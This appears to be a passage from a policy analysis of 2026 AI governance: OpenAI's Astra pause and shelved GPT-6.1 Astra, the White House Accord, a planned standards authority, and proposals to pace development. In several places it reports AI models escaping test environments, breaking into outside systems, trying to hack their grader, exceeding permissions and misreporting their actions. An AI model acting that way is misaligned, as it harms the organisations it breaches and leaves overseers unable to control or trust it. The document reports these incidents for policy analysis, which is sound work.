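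OpenAI's test of overall risk is a further protection, but each company applies it to its own model. B may be right that its model adds only a little danger once A's exists. Four more companies could reason the same way about their own models, and the five small increases might add up to a large one.

B also has to judge A's safeguards without fully seeing them. If A keeps some of them secret for security reasons, B could mistakenly think A's protections are weak and relax its own rules to match.

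None of this is inevitable, because both clauses allow a company to be more careful than they require. A's managers could wait another two months, and B's could choose not to relax. The example shows only that the written rules would not require them to do so.

### When OpenAI reached its own threshold

OpenAI had to apply its promise about training in August 2026. On 7 August, the company said it "cannot rule out" that an unreleased model, Astra, had Critical hacking abilities (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). It paused some of the work. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model at that level must have safeguards during development, and the company must "halt further development" until it has specified them.

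The pause affected training as well as the release. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI stopped about two weeks of reinforcement learning meant to prepare models for release and paused its largest frontier training run. (In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and developers reward good results.) It also introduced monitoring that checks every token, or fragment of text, a model produces. This monitoring is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and it adds about 20% to the computing power required.

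OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the company's new safeguards to the evidence about Astra and the earlier incident in which its models broke into Hugging Face's systems. The company had not been monitoring the model that escaped, because it had underestimated what the model could do.

On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI planned to release the model with stronger safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra went on sale that month.

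This is evidence that a safety framework can slow development. Delaying a company's largest training run is expensive, and a monitoring system that needs a fifth more computing power adds a lasting cost.

The episode also shows how much a company controls its own halt. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level, but it was still rewriting the framework eleven days after it first said that Astra might be at that level. OpenAI then decided which safeguards would be enough, and it had a plan for release less than four weeks after the first warning. The safeguards may have been good, but the 2025 promise had not specified what they should be.

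### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had planned to launch the model in October. The model was supposed to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at handling tasks without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

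Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the new model did worse than its predecessor on tests of whether it did only what it had permission to do and on tests of whether it truthfully reported what it had done during a task. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, adds that OpenAI had intended to use the model in both ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex.

The reported problem was the model's behaviour, and nobody described the model as crossing a new capability threshold. However, a model that ignores its limits is more dangerous if it is also expert at hacking. OpenAI's framework lists following instructions and avoiding deception among the factors that could make a capable model safe enough to use.

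The decision does show that a company in close competition will sometimes cancel a major launch because of its own tests. That deserves some weight, because critics of voluntary promises often assume that companies will always give in to commercial pressure. Giving up a planned launch was also probably a bigger sacrifice for OpenAI than most of the White House commitments were.

But OpenAI also had commercial reasons for caution. Customers don't want an agent that opens applications without permission and then misreports what it did. The company had released GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier, so it still had a new flagship to sell. Another incident so soon after the Hugging Face breach would have been very damaging. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A harder test of a promise to stop would be a model that customers badly wanted, that behaved well in ordinary use, and that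 a rival was about to match.

We can learn much less about coordination from this case. OpenAI set the threshold, ran the tests and made the decision, and no other developer promised to hold back a model in return. Cancelling a release also doesn't stop the research behind it, and OpenAI could use what it had learned in its next model. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October, described pacing as a matter for collective action among frontier developers combined with government intervention, and promised detailed proposals soon.

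To apply the same standard, Google or Anthropic would need to know which tests OpenAI used and what counted as a pass. Even then, Anthropic's policy would require it to try to match OpenAI's safeguards only if it had strong evidence that they were significantly better than its own and no more costly to adopt. It would not have to delay a model while it tried.

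## The 2026 White House Accord and the planned standards authority

On 29 September 2026, the day after OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised to hire outsiders to check their safety controls, which the 2023 commitments had not required. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were already planning a separate body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, to write safety standards and certify auditors. Neither the accord nor the reported plan for the authority specifies penalties.

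### What the six companies signed

Despite its name, the accord covers AI in general. On the day of the signing, Trump issued an executive order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. OpenAI sent its president, Greg Brockman. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a document of two pages, including a page of signatures. Most of its wording appears in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Each company that trains and deploys frontier models promises four layers of controls and audits:

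1. Internal controls. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. It looks for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and ensures that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal oversight team. The company empowers a team to make sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
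3. An external auditor or evaluator. An independent outsider assesses whether the controls are working as intended.
4. Board oversight. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The wording about hacking follows real incidents. Mascellino writes that Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed tests in which models went beyond their limits.

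Suppose a model under test gets onto the internet and logs in to another company's server. Under the first layer, the developer's monitoring should detect this and shut the model down. The internal team would then find out how the model escaped and make sure engineers fixed the vulnerability. Some months later, the external auditor might select the incident from the company's records and check whether the monitoring detected it in time and the fix worked. The board committee would read both reports and press managers to fix any remaining problems.

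The other three layers depend heavily on the first. If the monitoring misses the break-in, the internal team has nothing to investigate, and an auditor who sees only the company's records may never learn of it. This is a realistic worry because OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. A good auditor would notice an unmonitored model, but only if the company let the auditor see every model it was running. The accord does not specify how much access an auditor must have.

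It also lets each company choose its own auditor. The auditor's findings go to the board committee, and the company does not have to publish them. The public may therefore know only that an audit took place, although the signatories wrote that the four layers would give customers and the public confidence in the technology.

Zuckerberg called the accord "a start" and something "the whole industry could come to", according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). That helps explain why it is so short. Musk and Amodei run companies with very different approaches to safety, and a text both could sign was unlikely to contain much detail. The accord includes xAI, which was not part of the 2023 commitments, but lacks Microsoft and Amazon, which signed in 2023.

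### The December deadlines

The accord had no dates. On 3 December 2026 the six companies agreed to some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who once led the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the agency that supervises FINRA. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company has to do:

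| Due | What the company has to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team that watches over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for its technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for these controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check that it is complying |

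In early December none of these dates had arrived, so the accord's main result after nine weeks was the timetable itself. The companies still deserve some credit for it, because anyone can check whether a company has announced a roadmap by December 31, and most of the promises made in 2023 could not be checked this way.

Some of the deadlines will be easy to meet. OpenAI already has an internal safety group and a board committee that oversees its decisions, and Anthropic has an officer in charge of its safety policy. Both companies may be able to comply by assigning the work to existing teams. xAI, now part of SpaceX, has published less about how it manages safety and could have more to do to meet the timetable.

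The companies must hire their auditors a month before their minimum standards are due, which is odd because an auditor normally compares what a company does with a written standard. The auditors might help write the standards, which would use their expertise but leave them judging their own work. As Stan points out, there is also no deadline for finishing the audits. A company could hire a firm in December and spend all of 2027 agreeing on the scope of the audit without missing a deadline.

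The first audits may also be hard to compare because each company writes its own minimum. For example, one company might require monitoring of every model it runs, and another only of models on sale. Both could pass an honest audit, even though the second would not be monitoring the unreleased models most likely to surprise it.

### How the accord differs from the 2023 commitments

| | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord |
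|---|---|---|
| Scope | Eight subjects, including model weights, watermarks, bias and public reports | Controls on what models can do and how they behave, with hacking, biology and chemistry named |
| Checking | Outside experts help to test models; nobody checks whether companies keep their promises | An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee check the controls |
| Penalty | None | None |
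| Pace | No limit; companies promise to "develop and deploy" frontier systems | No limit; controls apply during training as well as after release |
| If a law follows | The promises end once regulations cover the same issues | The companies are committed whether or not a law requires the same steps |

The accord is much narrower than the 2023 commitments but has better provisions for checking, since any outside audit is an improvement on a promise that nobody verifies. However, it has no equivalent of the companies' 2023 promise to publish reports on their new models. Wang and colleagues gave points only for published evidence, so under their method a company could carry out the entire accord and score close to zero.

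The news site Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), called the accord "nonbinding". Consumer-protection law may still help slightly more than it did in 2023, because regulators can act on a definite false statement, such as a company announcing that it had hired an independent auditor when it had not.

The accord is weaker on pace than the 2024 Seoul commitments, because the companies promise to fix problems but not to stop training until they have done so. Basu summed up one of its terms as "press ahead". The meeting took place less than three weeks after Amodei had publicly appealed for slower development.

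The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to work out new safety standards as models improve. Three of the six companies were already planning an organisation to write such standards, so two groups of rival companies may soon be doing this work.

### How the plan for an authority lost its federal supervisor

In April, Thomas (2026) proposed in the legal publication Lawfare that the government regulate AI through a federally supervised body like FINRA. In June, Google published a framework with the same structure. Demis Hassabis gave the idea much more publicity with an essay on 14 July and told Axios that the body should be working before the end of the year. Under his plan, the industry would pay for the specialists and computing power, and the body would develop its tests with government agencies and national laboratories.

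Within a week the administration was considering a watchdog of its own, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Washington Legal Foundation (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Senator Dave McCormick were among those who liked the idea. But officials had not explained which tests they wanted, who would pay, or what part the SEC would play. The last question was awkward because the SEC regulates securities markets and has no particular expertise in testing AI, and because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was listed on a stock exchange.

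Stan reported in September that the plan for federal oversight had stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. Zuckerberg had reportedly advised Trump against a standards body, though it isn't clear how much his advice mattered. Even a signed order would probably not have made membership compulsory, since FINRA's power over brokerage firms comes from acts of Congress.

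The three companies went ahead without the government. They had been discussing a standards body before Amodei's appeal on 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. The Straits Times reported OpenAI's confirmation three days later. By the end of the month, the companies had a tentative name for the body and had considered several well-known people for chief executive.

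The three companies first sought a federal supervisor and settled for a private body, so it is hard to see the authority simply as a way to avoid regulation. But a private body also suits them well, because they can now design it without an agency reviewing their rules.

### What the authority would do

Reports describe three tasks: setting standards for testing models before release, setting standards for reporting safety incidents, and certifying outside auditors.

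Testing before release would need the most technical work. The authority would have to decide which dangers to test for, how hard testers should try to draw out a model's worst abilities, and what result counts as a failure. Each developer now answers these questions in its own safety framework, which is why Anthropic and OpenAI could reach different conclusions about the same model. A common test would make their results comparable. It would stop a dangerous release only if the authority also set a pass mark, and it is unclear from the reports whether the planned standards would include one.

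A standard for incidents would settle which events a company must report, to whom and how quickly. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI each decided when to disclose that their models had escaped from tests in 2026, and how much detail to give. A common rule might count any model's entry into an outside computer as an incident and require notice within, say, three days. The rule would be most useful if reports went to a government agency or the public as well as to the other members, since the Frontier Model Forum already gives its members a confidential way to share such information.

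The third task connects the authority to the White House accord. All six signatories need external auditors, but AI auditing is new and nobody yet decides who is qualified. Certification could keep out firms that know little about AI or depend too much on one client. But the signatories are due to hire their auditors in December and the authority may not open until early 2027, so they will probably hire before it has certified anyone.

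Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would also set the requirements for the firms that audit them. Accounting had a similar problem, as American firms largely supervised themselves until the energy company Enron collapsed. Congress then created a separate board in 2002 to inspect the auditors of listed companies. The AI authority could reduce this conflict of interest by giving people from outside the industry a majority on whichever committee grants certificates, but the reports do not describe how its board would work.

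### Why brokers obey FINRA

FINRA can enforce its rules because federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities with the public to join. It writes the rules, inspects its members and investigates suspected violations, and it can fine a firm, suspend it or expel it, which usually puts the firm out of business. The SEC supervises FINRA, reviewing its rules and keeping authority over its most important decisions, as the libertarian Cato Institute (2026) explains. The planned AI authority has neither compulsory membership nor a federal supervisor. Its members could agree by contract to pay fines, but the companies have announced no such agreement, and a company that disliked a fine could leave and keep selling its models.

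Under American law, FINRA's power depends on government supervision. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling one firm, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court reasoned that a private body probably could not lawfully use that much government power unchecked. If Congress ever made membership of the AI authority compulsory, it would almost certainly have to appoint an agency to oversee the authority.

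A small membership could also make the AI authority's staff reluctant to rule against a member such as Google. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so expelling one barely affects its fee income. If the AI authority had three members paying equal shares, losing one would cost it a third of its income.

The authority might still gain some influence without a law. Large customers could refuse to buy models that had not gone through its tests, insurers could charge more to cover such models, and the federal government could favour certified models in its own purchases. Any of these would make leaving expensive. FINRA's predecessor is a partial precedent. Financial firms could stay outside it for more than forty years before Congress made membership compulsory in 1983, but it had worked under the SEC's supervision from the beginning.

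### The dispute over self-regulation

Supporters of self-regulation argue that government is too slow for AI. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) argues that frontier AI changes faster than federal agencies ordinarily make rules. A rule that takes an agency two years to write could describe models that nobody uses any more. Cato sees a related advantage in technical organisations that could keep updating their tests and apply them only to the models that need them.

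The people who best understand frontier models mostly work for the companies that build them, and government salaries can't match what those companies pay. Hassabis proposes that the industry fund a body that can afford to hire such people. More broadly, Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

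Most of these arguments support a body with more public backing than the one now planned. Thomas and Hassabis both wanted federal supervision, and the Examiner was defending a body that the Trump administration was considering. FINRA also shows that speed and supervision are compatible, because the industry drafts the rules and the SEC reviews them. The case for private expertise is therefore good, but it doesn't justify a body that nobody in government can overrule.

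Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI, and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, criticised the idea of AI companies policing themselves (both reported by Stan). Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, had made a similar point in June. He welcomed Trump's order on early government access to models but warned that "voluntary frameworks are not enough" (Future of Life Institute, *FLI President on the White House Executive Order*, 2026).

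Opponents of big government object instead that bodies like FINRA use public powers without being accountable to the public. A 2025 article in the Washington Examiner called them an "administrative state inside the administrative state". The planned authority would have less power over companies than FINRA does, but it would be even less accountable. The Washington Legal Foundation, which favours free markets, compares the debate to an old joke in which a State Department memo offers the president nuclear war, inaction, or whatever the department wanted all along. On this view, a FINRA for AI looks moderate mainly because people compare it with seizing the companies or banning their work.

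Smaller competitors such as Cohere, whose chief executive complained of a "cartel", have the most practical objection, which is that the tests could favour the founders or cost too much. That would do the most harm if customers came to insist on certificates. Fees based on revenue and a public process for changing the tests would help. A government supervisor would help more, because small companies could appeal to it.

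The record of the 2023 commitments and the Frontier Model Forum supports the critics more. A private authority could still be useful if it produced good tests that a later law could adopt. The accord's signatories have accepted in writing that turning their promises into law may one day make sense. But any member can leave a private authority, so it is a poor substitute for a regulator when a company doesn't want to be restrained.

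### Would a certificate before release set a pace?

The authority would reportedly certify auditors, not models. But a standard for testing before release could easily become a rule that members may not release a model until it passes the test. Whether such a rule would slow AI development depends on how long a review takes, how many reviewers there are and how hard the test is to pass.

A fixed delay hardly changes the rate of progress. Suppose a company finishes a new model every three months and each model needs a 30-day review. The company can train the next model during the review, so it still releases a model every three months, but each one comes out a month later than it would have.

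A shortage of reviewers would have a larger effect. If five developers each submit four models a year, the authority receives 20. A review team that needs 30 days per model can handle about 12 a year, so it would fall eight models behind in the first year. Once the queue had built up, each developer could release a model only about every five months. With a second team, the authority could review 24 models a year, and the queue would mostly disappear. In this example, the authority's hiring budget would determine the pace of releases, even though nobody had chosen that pace.

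The authority could avoid a queue by letting companies release a model once a deadline has passed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework that works this way. Developers would have to submit models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal government's AI testing body, but the center could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if it missed the deadline. The institute concludes that the requirement would be only as strong as the center's capacity to keep up. A deadline would therefore keep an understaffed authority from delaying releases, but its checks would be weaker.

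A demanding pass mark could slow companies the most. If members had to show that a model would never enter an outside system without permission, and nobody knew how to make a model that reliable, they would all have to wait until someone found out. The safety standard would then slow releases even though the authority had set no explicit limit on their pace. The founding companies would know this when they chose the pass mark, and each would be tempted to set it just below what its own next model could achieve.

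Even a strict certificate would control only releases. A company could keep training stronger models and using them in its own research while it waited for approval to release them. This is a serious gap if the main worry is recursive self-improvement, because a model can speed up AI research without being released. To close the gap, the authority would have to review models before or during training, which the reported plan does not include.

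Companies outside the authority wouldn't have to wait for a review. If Meta and xAI stayed out, a month-long review would give them a month to catch up with Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each time one of the three launched a model. The three could probably accept that for a short test. They would find it much harder to accept a long queue or a pass mark that held back their best model, and without a law to keep them in, they could lower the standard or leave.

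## Calls and steps to slow development in 2026

Between July and November 2026, employees and then chief executives of the leading AI companies called publicly for slower development. OpenAI and Anthropic each delayed some training, at different times and for their own reasons. Neither has promised the other that it will slow down, and Google, Meta and SpaceX appear to have announced no delays.

### The employees' statement of July

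The 1,171 employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" that would let the world slow automated AI development deliberately. They did not ask anyone to slow down. They reasoned that companies may be close to automating AI research, that capabilities could then outgrow people's ability to understand or control them, and that society "may need the option to buy time".

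Because the request was so modest, people with different views could sign it. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, added a comment: "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI start-up Thinking Machines, signed to help establish "common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Something is common knowledge when everybody knows it and knows that the others know it. A research chief who privately favours slowing down may keep quiet for fear of being the only one. After July, senior scientists at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta could see one another's names on the list.

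The signatories' claim that the tools for pacing do not exist is only partly true. A company needs no new technology to stop its own training, as OpenAI showed a month later. But companies lack a reliable way to confirm that their competitors have stopped too, and governments have the same problem with other countries. The signatories wanted to build on existing work to monitor model releases, but this would miss most automated research, which happens inside a company before it releases anything.

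They did not describe the tools they wanted or the circumstances in which anyone should use them. Schulman hoped that companies would voluntarily start designing the tools before the government got involved.

### OpenAI pauses while Anthropic carries on

OpenAI's pause in August was the first time it had stopped any part of its development over safety concerns, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The pause was partial, as OpenAI kept running smaller training jobs to test its safeguards while its largest planned run stayed on hold, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the July signatories, told reporters that it was important to start building tools to coordinate the pace of development "across labs and across countries".

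Anthropic had taken a different view days earlier, saying that its most capable models did not require a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios noted that OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to have swapped roles. OpenAI had a more specific reason to stop, since its own models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. But the companies' public disagreement makes it unlikely that they were coordinating.

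At a meeting with all of OpenAI's staff, Sam Altman discussed the possibility of coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies, Siddiqui (2026) reported on 11 September in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. OpenAI was also so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new customers for its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. Because of this shortage, OpenAI would have given up less by postponing a large training run, since it could have used the chips to serve customers. Nothing suggests that this was Altman's motive.

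### Amodei's argument for slowing down

Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* the next day, shortly after a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a warning about the dangers of AI. Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down.

One was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. Amodei cited accounts of this from OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies are well placed to know, but they also benefit when people believe their models are improving quickly.

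The other reason was the Hugging Face incident. A large group of OpenAI's AI agents had, without being asked, attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. They had also tried to hack the system that was grading them. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. Amodei worried that a more capable group with equally bad aims could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months by building a network of hijacked computers that would be hard to remove. He thought the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

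That forecast is Amodei's own judgement, and he did not show how much more capable the agents would have to become. It also depends on defences improving more slowly than the agents. The underlying concern has better support than the forecast because Anthropic and other companies had seen similar, milder incidents. Amodei urged every developer to act as if the breach had been its own.

Campaigners called for a pause as early as 2023, but Amodei still thinks it would have made little sense then. Models could not yet act coherently on their own or deceive people significantly, so researchers would have learned little from extra time with them. Models now show many of the problems researchers need to study, and Amodei believes that an extra year or two before they reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk of a disaster.

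The essay sets out three steps, which need not happen strictly in this order:

- Embedded evaluators. Each frontier developer admits them to check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did.
- Coordination among democracies. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress", with government support where the law makes this difficult.
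- Global coordination. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, chiefly China.

Anthropic could therefore begin alone only with the evaluators, who would not slow anything by themselves.

Amodei ranked possible agreements for the global talks by difficulty, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release would be harder to agree on, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. He compared a speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

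Amodei hopes the plan will slow development by one or two years, but the democracies' lead over China may be too short for that. He wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China, since otherwise Chinese projects would overtake them. In November, he put that lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Even a perfect agreement among American companies could therefore slow development by a year at most, and perhaps only half a year. A longer slowdown would require the United States to extend its lead or persuade China to slow down as well.

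Part of Amodei's answer is to hold China back. The November essay calls for keeping export controls, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei also supports three bills in Congress for the same purpose. Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, thinks this is far from enough in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. The group believes making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, and so probably requires a deal with China. It wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States is serious.

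### What the rivals agreed to

Three of Amodei's competitors responded within nine hours, as Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, recounts:

| Who | What they endorsed on 12 September | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, SpaceX | "Dario is right" | Which of the steps SpaceX would take, if any |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | The need to "pace the frontier", and evaluators with employee-like access at OpenAI | When the evaluators would start, and any limit on the rate of progress |
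| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The essay's general direction | The details, which "need working through", and what Google itself would do |

Musk's reply was the most surprising because he had not joined earlier industry calls for a slowdown. It was also the easiest to give, since it did not commit SpaceX to anything. Berkowitz mentions no reply from Mark Zuckerberg, although Meta AI's chief scientist had signed the July statement.

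Only Altman made a promise, and it was about access for evaluators, a practice that does not itself limit pace.

Altman also said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, ABC News reported. In a longer statement that month, he backed independent auditors and shared standards but added that pacing did not mean stopping, according to Kanchwala in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*.

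Altman had also just told Fortune that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. That decision cost OpenAI more than a supportive post would, but it did not slow any training.

The agreement was broad partly because "pacing" can mean either taking more care at the same speed or going more slowly. Berkowitz wanted to see whether the companies would agree on what "slow" meant and then follow through.

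President Trump did not join the calls for a slowdown. ABC News listed his pushback, competition and the pursuit of profit among the obstacles to a coordinated slowdown, and said the White House did not want to lose its edge over China. The accord Trump signed with the companies later that month did not limit the pace of development.

David Sacks, a former Trump official, argued that slowing down would let adversaries catch up, but dared OpenAI and Anthropic to do it voluntarily if they meant what they said. Otherwise, he wrote, people would know that the appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt by companies to shape rules for their own benefit.

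### What the companies did

OpenAI and Anthropic have each taken steps that go beyond words:

| Company and date | What it put off | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Two weeks of reinforcement learning, and its largest planned run for longer | The Hugging Face breach and Astra's hacking abilities |
| OpenAI, September | Training of its most powerful models | An internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet |
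| Anthropic, November to January | Pretraining of its next model, by at least six weeks | A higher standard of security and alignment |
| Anthropic, from November | General release of new frontier models | Its filters against misuse need to improve |
| Anthropic, after each frontier advance | Use of the new model in capabilities research, for 14 days | A first step toward a speed limit on self-improvement |

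The September delay comes from Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra that month.

Amodei announced Anthropic's three delays on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The pretraining delay does not affect the models that Anthropic already sells. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company has also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance its models to work that includes alignment. Johnson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei could extend the delay if the company is not satisfied with its progress by January.

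Under Anthropic's experimental 14-day wait, if the company finished training a model on 1 March and the model was a clear advance on anything before it, Anthropic's researchers could not use it to improve the capabilities of future models until 15 March. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would like the law to impose a similar wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, so the company's own wait is less than a quarter of the shortest period he recommends.

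That proposal is part of an outline for legislation that takes up much of the November essay. Amodei wants a law to require risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, and a limit on the speed of self-improvement. Under the outline's final principle, the government could block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. By the time the essay appeared, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, as it had promised in September.

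On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They use "superintelligence" in its usual sense of AI far more capable than humans, not as the White House's name for all AI. Altman explained in a post that the limits could rise as safety measures improve and people become more capable (quoted in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Landymore, 2026). Developers would also have to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each new capability threshold, according to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026).

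A limit set relative to human intelligence would restrict the pace of development, because even a company with excellent safeguards would have to stop at it. But it is hard to measure how much smarter a model is than a person when the model is far better at mathematics and worse at other things. OpenAI also thinks it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", so the proposal may not restrain its near-term plans.

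Google, Meta and SpaceX signed the White House accord in September, but none of the three appears to have followed OpenAI or Anthropic in delaying a training run.

### Why six weeks may postpone danger by only days

The AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay will postpone the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 5% to 7% of the delay's length. The estimate comes from the group's own model of AI progress, which projects how much later certain milestones would arrive under a given policy.

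The estimate is so low because Anthropic is delaying only one stage of its work. During the six weeks, its researchers can still test ideas on smaller models and look for better training methods. The run that starts in January can use what they learn, so it should produce a somewhat better model than a November run would have, which makes up for much of the delay.

A waiting period has a larger effect because it holds back the research itself, and does so again with each new model. Lifland reports these median delays:

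| Policy | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

By these figures, Anthropic's 14-day wait could matter several times as much as its six-week delay, which got the headlines. The numbers for the longer wait are based on the assumption, which Lifland calls generous, that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Anthropic has adopted its wait only as an experiment and only for models that advance the frontier, so the real effect may be smaller than the table shows.

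All these estimates are very uncertain. The group thinks its model slightly understates the effect of the pretraining delay, and the medians for the longer wait come from a wide range of possible outcomes. The group also campaigns to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), and an estimate that small voluntary steps achieve little supports its case for bigger ones. Still, it called the 14-day wait "non-negligible", so it did not dismiss everything Anthropic did. The precise number of days deserves little weight, but the reasoning is sound, since a company that keeps doing research keeps making progress.

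The estimate also leaves out Anthropic's stated reason for the delay, which is to gain time to protect its model weights and improve alignment. A hundred more people working on safety might reduce the risk even if dangerous capabilities arrive on almost the same date. Nobody outside Anthropic can yet tell how much safer the January model will be.

If Lifland is right, the delay may also shrink Anthropic's lead over OpenAI by much less than six weeks, because a company that keeps improving its methods in the meantime does not lose six weeks of technical progress. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", which is fair if the next product reaches customers six weeks late.

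### Coordination, parallel conduct or signalling

The events of 2026 look mostly like parallel conduct and signalling rather than coordination. Companies coordinate when each acts partly because the others have agreed to do the same. In parallel conduct, they act similarly but independently because they face similar risks. Companies signal when they act or speak publicly to show rivals, governments or customers what they intend.

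The timing of the two slowdowns is the best evidence against coordination. When OpenAI paused in August, Anthropic said its own models did not need a pause. Anthropic delayed pretraining in November, the same month OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra. If the companies had agreed to slow down together, they would have stopped at the same time, so that neither gave the other a chance to catch up.

Each company also acted for its own reasons. OpenAI was responding to failures in its systems and to a threshold in its safety framework. Anthropic said no incident had prompted its delay, and it did not make the delay conditional on competitors' actions. It could end the delay in January, or extend it, without consulting anyone.

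Amodei presented Anthropic's steps as signals, calling them "a demonstration of our belief" in the principles proposed for legislation. They were probably meant for several audiences. A new Congress was due to take office in January, and a company that already follows a rule can more credibly ask lawmakers to impose it on everyone. Rivals could see that Anthropic was willing to go first. Both companies also met part of Sacks's challenge by slowing some of their work without waiting for the government.

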